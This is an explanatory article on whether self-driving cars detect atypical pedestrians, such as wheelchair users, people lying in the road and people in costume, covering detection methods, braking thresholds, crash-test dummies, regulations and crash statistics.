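In late November 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with a passenger drove past a man lying face down on a street in Los Angeles while police officers pointed guns at him. The taxi did not hit anyone. El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025) report in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* that officers were arresting the man at about 3:40 a.m. after chasing a stolen vehicle. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the taxi turned left at a junction where several police cars had their lights and sirens on, and passed the truck involved in the stop. Officers then directed it out of the area.

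Waymo told El-Bawab and colleagues that its car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an unblocked area where other cars were also driving. The company added that the car left within seconds, according to The Daily Dot's *“Incredible”: Waymo robotaxi casually drives into active LAPD standoff in viral video* (2025). The police account partly supports Waymo's, as Newser's *Waymo Robotaxi Rolls Into LAPD Felony Arrest in LA* reports that officers had not yet fully stopped traffic at the junction.

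The video cannot show whether the car detected the man on the ground, because a car that had detected him and calculated that its path was clear could have driven past in the same way as one that had missed him. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the car's record of what it detected and how much room its planned path left him.

The main danger to the passenger was gunfire, and a human driver would probably have recognised that risk from the officers' drawn weapons. Detecting the man perfectly would not have been enough to keep the passenger safe. He was unlikely to move into the car's path, so a system that considered only collisions had little reason to avoid the street. Stopping beside the truck could have been worse than driving on, so the car needed to recognise the danger before it turned.

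## Avoiding a person the car cannot name

One of Google's test cars in Mountain View encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving project, showed the encounter in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. In a radio interview, Siegel's *Google Makes the Case for a Hands-Off Approach to Self-Driving Cars*, he added that the woman was holding a broom and that she and the duck went round in a figure eight before leaving the road.

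Urmson said the car slowed down and drove safely. No driving handbook covers such a scene, so he wanted the car to recognise that something very unusual was happening and give it space until the road cleared. Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets* quotes him telling a conference that a car must be able to determine "this is weird" and wait. In the radio interview he said only that Google's cars were "starting to be able to do this".

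Urmson did not say how the software had labelled the woman. The car may have slowed because its software recognised the scene as unfamiliar, or just because something was moving in the space ahead. The second explanation requires much less sophisticated software, and it suggests a simple safety rule that the car should not drive into an occupied space, whatever is in it. The rule relies on class-agnostic obstacle detection, which detects objects without identifying them. It would protect a wheelchair user travelling backwards, a child dressed as a planet and a man lying in the road, as long as the sensors register them.

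In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues argue that avoiding obstacles requires no labels. A car avoids every obstacle if it stays outside the combined area they fill, so the software can merge them all into one filled area. But obstacles move, so the car needs to know which area they will fill when it arrives. The argument assumes this area is known, and Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help to predict it.

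### From lidar points to an obstacle

Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, a geometric method that uses no neural network. A lidar has a stack of lasers, 64 in their example, so in each direction it returns a column of points. The software works up each column from the bottom:

1. It assumes that the lowest point is on the ground.
2. It draws a line from each point to the next and measures the line's angle to the horizontal. On a flat road the angle stays near zero.
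3. Where the angle changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle, along with every point above it in the column.
4. It groups neighbouring obstacle points into clusters and draws a box around each.

An upright surface hit by two beams always passes the test in step 3, whether it is a leg, a wheel or a cardboard box. The line from the last ground point to the first point on the surface rises at some angle A, and the line between the two points on the surface is vertical. The angle therefore changes first by A and then by 90 − A degrees. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more.

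Whether two beams hit an object depends on its height and distance. In the previous section's example, the beams are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so at least two are sure to hit any upright surface that rises 35 centimetres from the ground. At 60 metres the surface has to rise 42 centimetres, so a man lying in the road, 40 centimetres high, might be hit by only one. A single point counts as an obstacle only if the line up to it is steep enough. Bansal and colleagues calculated that the lowest obstacle detectable by the lidar used for the Waymo Open Dataset was under half a metre high throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

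They then tested the method on 16 clear-weather scenes from that dataset, in which 7,565 of the 98,224 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic check accepted the detections of 7,402 of these and listed the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to labelled boxes that were too large or off-centre, and ten to a single vehicle that the software had split in two. This is a strong result, but the same vehicles and people recur from frame to frame, the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and they do not report how many of the 7,565 obstacles were people.

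### Grids that record movement

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is full. Nuss, Reuter and colleagues (2016), in *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, describe how. A laser beam that passes over a cell suggests that the cell is free, and the cell where the beam stops is probably occupied. Cells behind that one remain unknown. Each new reading updates the odds:

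new odds of occupied = old odds × P(occupied | reading) / P(free | reading)

If a cell starts at even odds of being occupied and three readings in a row each indicate a 70% chance that it is, the odds rise to (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

To estimate movement, the software fills an occupied cell with particles, each a guess at a position and a velocity. Before the next reading, it moves every particle along at its velocity, then gives more weight to those that land in cells where the sensors detect something. It discards the particles with little weight and copies the others. If a wheelchair is moving at 2.8 metres per second, a particle with a velocity of 1 metre per second falls 18 centimetres further behind it every tenth of a second, and the software soon discards it. The remaining particles have roughly the right velocity. The version in *Dual-Weight Particle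 Filter for Radar-Based Dynamic Bayesian Grid Maps* (2023) gives each cell three probabilities: that it is empty, that something stationary occupies it, and that something moving occupies it. On such a grid, the woman in Mountain View would appear as a patch of cells occupied by something moving, behind a much smaller patch.

Neural networks can also learn to find objects of any kind. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that merging all the classes of an existing 3D detector into one class called "object" is ineffective for this. The paper's method instead uses knowledge from models trained on ordinary images.

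### Flagging what fits no category

A grid shows that a space is occupied but not whether the thing occupying it is unusual. Waymo's promise of extra caution near people in dinosaur costumes depends on out-of-distribution detection, which scores each point by how badly it fits the categories the network has learned.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, built a system called LIDO that does this in two ways. The network turns every lidar point into a list of numbers. During training, LIDO averages the lists for each class into a prototype, so there is a typical "car" list and a typical "person" list. A new point looks unfamiliar if its list is unlike every prototype and the network's confidence is spread over many classes. A second part of the network learns to produce large numbers for familiar points, so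 small numbers are another sign of something new. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score is

½ × [(1 − similarity to the nearest prototype) × uncertainty + (1 − size / 5)]

where size is the sum of the squared numbers in the second list, and the last bracket counts as zero if size is above 5. With invented values, a point on an ordinary car might have a similarity of 0.95, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a size of 6, for a score of 0.0025. A point on something strange might have 0.5, 0.8 and 2, for a score of 0.5.

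Researchers can test such systems on two datasets of real streets. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) mostly shows objects such as chairs and a computer monitor placed on quiet roads by day. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) adds night, rain and snow. The last column below gives the share of familiar points that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

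| Dataset | Method | Average precision (out of 100) | Familiar points wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU | Best earlier method | 5.17 | 58.05% |
| STU | LIDO | 14.99 | 34.29% |
| *DriveOSS* | LIDO | 4.44 | 32.66% |
| *DriveOSS* | Method with the highest precision | 12.57 | 100% |

LIDO is a clear improvement, but no car could brake for everything it flags. A typical scan in the STU data has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unfamiliar objects. If there are 30, LIDO has to flag about 34,000 familiar points to catch 28 or 29 of them, so only one flag in 1,200 is right. Software could reduce false alarms a good deal by discarding flags away from the road and requiring several together. Nekrasov and colleagues also found that the networks often labelled large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence. Labelling a person as a vehicle would be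 a worse mistake than labelling a chair in the road as a pedestrian, which is harmless.

Yan and colleagues found that adding cameras improved recognition of familiar classes in ordinary scenes, but with some methods it made unfamiliar objects harder to pick out.

The unfamiliar objects that Yan and colleagues list are boxes, ladders, backpacks, shopping trolleys and similar objects, not people, so the results are only indirect evidence about people in costume. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that some earlier researchers often treated the rare or excluded classes of existing datasets as the unknowns. Those classes could include wheelchairs, which the nuScenes challenge dropped, so some of this earlier work may have tested wheelchairs incidentally.

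### When to brake

A car that registers something ahead has to weigh the chance that it is a person against the chance that it is a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust. If p is the probability that the car will hit a person unless it brakes, it should brake when

p × (cost of hitting a person) > (1 − p) × (cost of needless braking)

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the expected harms of braking and not braking are equal when p / (1 − p) = 1/10,000, where p is the probability that the object is a person. The car should therefore brake when p is above about 0.0001. Many people would choose a higher ratio, which would lower this threshold further.

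No detector's confidence is reliable at a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Beemelmanns and colleagues' camera detector has an average calibration error of 8.6 percentage points, which is 860 times the threshold. To show by the 3/n rule that a given kind of reading comes from a person less than once in 10,000 times, a tester would need 30,000 independent readings of that kind, none of them from a person.

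False alarms are the larger problem. Urmson estimated that a self-driving car makes about ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. Suppose that the car takes one reading per decision, that a person is in danger in one reading in a million, and that the detector raises an alarm in 99% of those readings and 0.1% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds that a person is in danger by 990, to about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the threshold for braking, so the car should brake at every alarm. It would brake about 36 times an hour, and about 999 of every 1,000 stops would be unnecessary.

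Under the rule, those stops are worth making, but in practice nobody would ride in the car, and a driver following it might soon run into it. Urmson said in his talk that people will never buy a car that stops at random around town. The rule also gives every needless stop the same weight, although the thirtieth in an hour is worse than the first because passengers and other drivers lose patience.

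Better evidence solves much of this problem. If errors in successive readings are independent, three alarms in a row raise the odds that a person is there to about 970 to 1, and three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours. Waiting for the second and third readings takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. But real errors persist, because a cloud of steam is still there a tenth of a second later, so a second type of sensor may be worth more than another reading from the first. Urmson plotted necessary braking against needless braking as a curve. Changing the threshold moves a car along the curve, which increases or reduces both kinds of braking, but adding sensors raises the curve, so the car can do more of the necessary braking with no more needless braking.

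The rule compares braking with doing nothing, but a car can also slow down gently while it gathers more evidence. Suppose slowing gently is a hundredth as bad as a needless stop and prevents half the expected harm. It is then worthwhile whenever p is above one in 500,000, and slowing by mistake delays the passengers by about a second.

Slowing early also gives the car more time to identify an object. A car at 50 km/h that detects something 40 metres ahead can wait 1.1 seconds before it has to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it immediately starts slowing at 1.5 metres per second squared, it can wait 2.1 seconds before braking that hard, and it gets nine more readings in the extra time. By then it has slowed to 39 km/h. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car speeds up again. Uber's software kept the car at nearly full speed during its one-second braking delay.

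Urmson listed this as one of three differences between self-driving cars and driver assistance. When a pedestrian might step off the kerb, a self-driving car can "slow down, take a better look", as one apparently did for the woman and the duck.

### What the rule leaves out

Staying out of filled space requires a forecast of which space will be full. Without a label, software can assume the worst. Bansal and colleagues consider everywhere an obstacle could reach before the car stops, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. Take a car at 36 km/h, which needs 2.5 seconds to stop at 4 metres per second squared. An object standing at the kerb that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared might move

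½ × 2 × 2.5² = 6.25 metres

in that time. The car would have to brake for every bin, signpost and parked bicycle within about six metres of its path. Planning on an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared reduces the distance to 1.6 metres, which on many streets still includes most of what stands along the kerb. To drive at a normal speed, the car needs some reason to believe that a signpost will stay put, and a label supplies one. So a car can stop for an object without a label, but it often needs one to keep going. The danger is that a man crouching at the kerb whom the software labels a bin loses the protection that he would have had as an unknown object.

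Measuring a person's velocity only partly makes up for not recognizing them. The earlier particle methods that Nuss and colleagues review all assume that objects keep a constant speed and direction. That assumption works for a few tenths of a second, but it soon fails for a woman moving in a figure eight.

Avoiding occupied space is also not enough at a crossing. A woman waiting on the pavement fills no part of the road, so a car could drive past her without entering occupied space. To yield, it has to recognise that she is probably a person and probably wants to cross. A car could be programmed to give way to anything of roughly human size beside a crossing, but it might then wait a long time for a discarded wardrobe. The rule also sets no minimum distance, so a car could pass 20 centimetres from a wheelchair user at 50 km/h without breaking it.

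The car may not detect that some people are occupying space at all. Nekrasov and colleagues report that methods that remove the ground from lidar data miss many smaller objects, and that the results depend heavily on the settings. Depth Clustering also needs a ground point in front of the obstacle. In Bansal and colleagues' test, the main roof lidar's nearest ground point was 6.7 metres away, so they excluded 5,194 closer obstacles. Extra sensors low on the car can cover part of this zone. The woman whom the Cruise robotaxi dragged was even closer, and the car's body hid most of her from its lidar. Rain, fog and smoke can weaken a beam's return or send it back early, but Bansal and colleagues' calculations assume that neither happens.

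A parked van can also hide a child from the car's sensors. An occupancy grid marks the cells behind the van as unknown instead of free, because the sensors have no view of them. The car can use this to choose a speed low enough to stop in time if somebody steps out.

### Two ways to write the requirement

A regulator or a company could write the rule "detect every pedestrian" or the rule "do not enter occupied space". The first rule requires a definition of a pedestrian, and definitions differ across laws and datasets. A tester can measure how often a detector misses the people in a test, but the result applies only to bodies like theirs. Nobody can prove that a detector will find every pedestrian, because nobody can list all the forms a person may take and no current method can verify a network as large as the detector's on every possible image.

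The second requirement describes a physical fact that a tester can check with a block of foam, and part of it can be proved. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put Depth Clustering alongside ordinary driving software as a safety layer. The layer compares its own obstacles with the objects on the driving software's list. If one is missing from the list and could be in the car's way before the car can stop, the layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car will then never hit a stationary obstacle above a chosen height, provided that the sensors work as assumed and the speed stays below

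v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance at which the layer is sure to detect the obstacle, less a safety margin. In their simulation, with a = 7.5 metres per second squared, L = 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). Working backwards, D was about 21 metres. The delay was optimistic, since the layer's slowest measured run took nearly five times as long, but correcting for that lowers the limit only to 17.4.

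In 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's way, a car whose driving software had lost track of that vehicle did as well below the limit as one that braked from the start.

The proof covers less than the requirement because it doesn't apply to someone who walks into the car's path. The layer also stops intervening as soon as the driving software lists the object, even if the car is going to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer, which the car might hit because swerving or stopping could cause a worse crash. They include the Tempe crash among the failures that motivate their design, but Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg until the impact. Whether the layer would have braked for her depends on whether an object that the software tracks but ignores counts as listed.

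| | "Detect every pedestrian" | "Do not enter occupied space" |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a definition of | A pedestrian | The smallest obstacle that counts |
| A test can measure | The miss rate for each kind of person included | Collisions with objects of a given size and speed |
| Provable today | No | For still obstacles, below a set speed, in clear air |
| A car can comply and still | Detect someone and hit them | Fail to yield, or pass too close |

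Neither sentence is enough alone. A parked car satisfies the second, so that sentence also needs a limit on needless stops. No moving car can always obey it, because a person may step out a metre in front of the bumper. A workable version would require the car to drive slowly enough to stop before hitting any obstacle above a stated height that is in its path or could foreseeably enter it.

Who the guarantee protects would then depend on the stated height. Bansal and colleagues used 0.75 metres, to represent the back of a saloon car. That would exclude nearly everyone lying in the road. Lowering the height to 0.4 metres would include many of them, but detection would be guaranteed only at a shorter distance. If that distance were 10 metres, the same formula would limit the car to 44 km/h.

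## Which bodies safety tests and regulations cover

The main tests of cars on sale in the United States and Europe use two pedestrian dummies, an adult and a child. Both are upright, and neither is in a wheelchair or a costume.

### The US braking rule

The US regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in 2024 and explains it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The standard requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. A vehicle travelling at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h must brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In track tests, it must not touch the pedestrian dummy.

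The adult dummy represents a man of average size, and the child dummy represents a six- or seven-year-old. Their legs swing when they move, but their arms stay still. Both wear a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes, and their skin may be any shade from very light to very dark. A moving dummy must face the way it is going, so no test includes a person who travels backwards, as Treviranus's friend does. A stationary dummy stands with its back to the car.

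In the dark tests, ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, about as much light as the moon gives. The car has to pass with low beams and again with high beams. Only the daylight tests include a child, so the rule has no test of whether a car stops for a child at night.

The rule also limits needless braking. At 80 km/h, a car must not brake sharply for a 2.5-centimetre-thick steel plate lying flat on the road, or when it passes between two parked vehicles. These tests are sensible, but no test checks whether a car brakes for a person lying down.

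The legal duty may be wider than the tests. It covers "a pedestrian", and the standard defines "pedestrian test mannequin" but not "pedestrian". A wheelchair user could therefore argue that the duty protects her too, even though a manufacturer could pass every test without trying its system on a wheelchair.

Even the standard adult male test dummy is hard for cars to avoid at night. In NHTSA's low-beam tests of six cars from the 2023 model year, four met the requirement when the dummy crossed from the right, three when it stood still, and one when it moved along the road ahead of the car.

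Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, this is only a proposal, so the 2029 date still stands. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and early tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "unnecessary" and found it especially puzzling because the government is trying to speed up the deployment of automated cars (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

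### What the regulator said about wheelchairs

While NHTSA was drafting the rule, the American Foundation for the Blind asked it to use more inclusive dummies, including ones that represent women and short adults. Other commenters suggested dummies with wheelchairs, walking frames, mobility scooters or canes. NHTSA replied that it was interested, but that dummies with mobility aids needed "more development, research, and testing". It promised to follow their progress "for possible inclusion in the standard at a future date".

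It gave similar answers to other requests. It knew of no standard for a dummy representing a small woman, and of no consumer testing programme that used one. It lacked the research to specify clothes other than the black shirt and blue trousers, or to require dummies that give off body heat.

The agency's main defence was that its two dummies reasonably represent the pedestrians whom cars hit. IIHS had also told it that there was no evidence that braking systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy. This is somewhat reassuring about women, but much less so about wheelchair users, whose shape and movement differ far more from the dummy's. In a later IIHS test, reflective strips stopped one car from braking at all, which is a reason to doubt that success with one outfit carries over to another.

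NHTSA's priorities are easier to defend, because about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, while wheelchair users account for roughly 1.5%. If the agency could improve only one test, a harder night test would probably save more lives. But it could add a wheelchair dummy without dropping the night tests, and choosing tests only by how many lives they would save would exclude every small group indefinitely.

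### Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP, a European body that gives new cars safety ratings, cannot ban a car, but it has influence because buyers and manufacturers care about the score. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies adult and child figures using ISO 19206-2, the same international standard that the US rule uses. Its *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) uses the same two figures.

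| Figure | US rule: car's speed and light | Euro NCAP: car's speed and light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult running across at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Child emerging from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h, day and dark | No such frontal test |
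| Adult walking ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for warnings, day and night |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | No such test | 10–25 km/h, no separate night test |

Euro NCAP is more demanding about children, though in most of these tests it gives partial credit to a car that slows down but still hits the dummy.

Its protocol also goes further than the US rule by rewarding robustness, meaning good performance when the standard test changes slightly. Laboratories can vary the figure's speed, direction or starting point. The protocol also covers variations in "appearance", meaning the same type of road user with a different colour, shape or accessories, which seems to include costumes. Laboratories don't test these variations on a track. Instead, the manufacturer submits evidence from real driving that its system can detect and classify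 them. A wheelchair might count as a different "type" of road user, which requires the same kind of evidence, but the protocol's examples are goods vehicles, mopeds and standing scooters.

Manufacturers also have little incentive to account for variations in pedestrians' appearance. Robustness is worth one of the ten points for pedestrian tests, and the variations that apply to a test share its robustness points equally. If eight applied to every test, as they do to several of the car-to-car tests, appearance would be worth an eighth of a point, and ignoring it would barely affect a car's rating.

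From 2026, Euro NCAP's frontal crash tests take more account of older people and children in the car, using simulations and sled tests, which reproduce the forces of a crash on a sled. Euro NCAP could take a similar approach to pedestrians, using simulations to cover many kinds of bodies and a few physical dummies to check the results.

### Why test dummies have standard shapes

US law requires safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. If a car fails in one laboratory and passes in another because their dummies differ, a manufacturer can reasonably contest the failure. The specifications therefore include the dummy's height, its colour, how its legs move and how strongly it reflects radar at different distances.

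A test dummy's legs need to move because radar measures speed. As a person walks, each leg swings faster and then slower than the torso, which produces a recognisable spread of speeds called the micro-Doppler effect. A person in a wheelchair produces a different pattern, from turning wheels and moving arms, and a metal frame may reflect radar more strongly than a body. To make a wheelchair test target, engineers would have to measure real wheelchairs, agree on acceptable ranges, and build a copy soft enough for a car to hit at 60 km/h without damage.

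Specifying a wheelchair dummy should be feasible, since ISO already has specifications for bicycle and motorcycle dummies, which also have wheels and a rider. But neither the US rule nor Euro NCAP's frontal protocol includes one. According to AI Online, a motor-industry site, the full range of Euro NCAP-approved targets from one supplier, AB Dynamics, includes pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Some company may have built a wheelchair dummy for its own tests, but without a shared specification, its results would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

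NHTSA is waiting for a standard wheelchair dummy, but suppliers have little reason to develop one until a regulator or rating body will use it. NHTSA could resolve this by paying for the research. It began studying pedestrian braking in 2011, published a draft test procedure in 2019 and issued the rule in 2024. Adding a wheelchair dummy could take less time because the moving platforms and most of the procedure already exist.

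If tests used a single standard wheelchair, manufacturers could tune their systems to it, and those systems could then do worse on unfamiliar chairs, as the detector in *X World* did. A laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping several chairs and choosing one at random, much as Euro NCAP already chooses which speeds and impact points to test.

### Rules for cars without drivers

Emergency braking is a backup for a human driver. For automated driving systems, regulators rely more on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is based on safety cases and lists many hazards for developers to consider, including hazards to people outside the car. An assessor can ask for evidence about wheelchair users even though no standard dummy represents them, but UL 4600 sets no pass mark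 for that evidence.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, forbids the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when some risk to human life is unavoidable. This would prohibit software that treated a disabled person's life as less valuable. The rule does not protect someone the software fails to detect, which is the more likely danger.

A UN working party approved the text of a regulation on automated driving in January 2026. The regulation combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and reports from cars in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027. The Act mentions disabled people in its rules on permits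 for automated taxis and buses, which require officials to consider what they would learn from a service about serving older or disabled passengers, but its safety standard for people outside the car is general.

None of these four documents sets a maximum rate at which a car may miss wheelchair users, people in costume or people lying down, though a regulator applying any of them could ask for such a figure. Using human drivers as a benchmark also requires care, because a car could match their poor record with wheelchair users and still not be safe enough.

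The US has no equivalent federal test for automated driving systems, but NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess them. According to a notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the agency expects to choose driving skills that it can assess with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Nearly the same criteria led NHTSA to use two dummies in its braking rule. If it applies them in the same way, its tests for driverless cars may also include only standard bodies.

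### What disability groups have asked for

The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), which published Moura's brief, has asked for assurance that automated cars can recognise disabled people outside the vehicle. Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, repeated the request to the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, and described making it to a committee that advises the Department of Transportation. She mentioned "modeling and anecdotes" of automated cars speeding up when they meet a wheelchair user, but gave no source. If she meant Treviranus's test, her account differs from that of Treviranus, who described models that proceeded, which could mean they kept the same speed.

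Most of the requests Tyson lists concern passengers. For example, 15 disability organisations asked Congress to consider disabled travellers in every federal rule on automated vehicles and to let people bring disability claims in court. Access to vehicles is a real need, and it is easier to put into law than pedestrian detection because an inspector can see whether a taxi has a ramp but would find it much harder to check whether the taxi detects a wheelchair user at night.

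Tyson reports no industry reply on detection. She says companies have paid for research and set up disability advisory councils but have not made wheelchair-accessible vehicles a priority. NHTSA's answer about the dummies is still the clearest official one. The agency accepted the aim but gave no date.

Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, has a broader standard on accessible and equitable AI, which Treviranus helped to develop. It calls for disabled people to take part throughout the design and use of AI systems, and for organisations to look for harms to them that overall statistics can hide. The standard is voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory, and it covers AI in general, so it contains no driving test. For pedestrian detection, it would mainly give regulators a reason to ask for results broken down by group.

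### What crash records can show

Crash reports may only partly make up for tests that omit wheelchair users or people in costume. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The form records what the vehicle hit, with categories such as pedestrian and cyclist, and how badly anyone was hurt, but it has no separate field for wheelchair use, clothing or posture. Those details appear only if the company mentions them in its written description, which it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

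Ordinary crash statistics, including NHTSA's annual count of pedestrian deaths, have similar gaps, so comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers rely on incomplete data for both.

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, gave the same percentage. This is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians overall, although the company chose the method and the size of the reduction is uncertain. If, for example, a 92% reduction meant three crashes where 38 were expected, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, allowing for chance.

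Even an exact average across all pedestrians would not determine how many people in a small group are injured. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 pedestrians over some distance, including 15 wheelchair users, and robotaxis would injure 80 pedestrians in total over the same distance, a 92% reduction. Each row below fits that reduction.

| Wheelchair users injured by robotaxis | Change for wheelchair users | Change for everyone else |
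|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% fewer | 91.9% fewer |
| 15 | None | 93.4% fewer |
| 30 | Twice as many | 94.9% fewer |

The average is equally compatible with robotaxis being perfect for wheelchair users and with their being twice as dangerous as human drivers.

### The rule of three

A company could answer that its cars have never injured a wheelchair user. How much this proves depends on how many injuries anyone should have expected. If each encounter independently has a probability p of ending badly, the chance of no bad outcome in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

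(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three (3/n), used in earlier sections, works poorly when n is small. Euro NCAP usually checks three randomly chosen runs from the standard range of each pedestrian test. By the exact formula, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so the rating also depends on the manufacturer's predictions for the other runs.

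The same reasoning applies to miles driven. About 75 wheelchair users die as pedestrians each year in the US, where people drive 3 trillion miles a year, or roughly one such death per 40 billion miles. At that rate, cars would be expected to cause 0.005 deaths over 200 million miles, about Waymo's total in early 2026. If no such deaths occurred over that distance, the upper limit on the expected number would be three, so the cars' death rate could still be up to 600 times the national one.

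Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give a tighter limit. In 2019, the US had about 12 injured pedestrians for every one killed. If that ratio holds for wheelchair users, about 900 are injured each year, or one per 3.3 billion miles. A record of no injuries over 200 million miles would rule out only rates more than 50 times the national one. Showing that robotaxis are no worse than average would take about 10 billion miles without such an injury. The required distance could be shorter, because robotaxis drive in cities and meet more wheelchair users per mile, but it would still far exceed the present record.

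None of this is evidence that robotaxis are dangerous to wheelchair users, because the crash record is too small to reveal even a large difference in risk. Encounters would be more informative, since a car may pass many wheelchair users for every one it endangers. If a company examined 3,000 separate encounters and its software had detected the person in time in all of them, the company could put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. Human reviewers or a separate detection system would have to find those encounters, because the software's log doesn't include wheelchair users it failed to detect.
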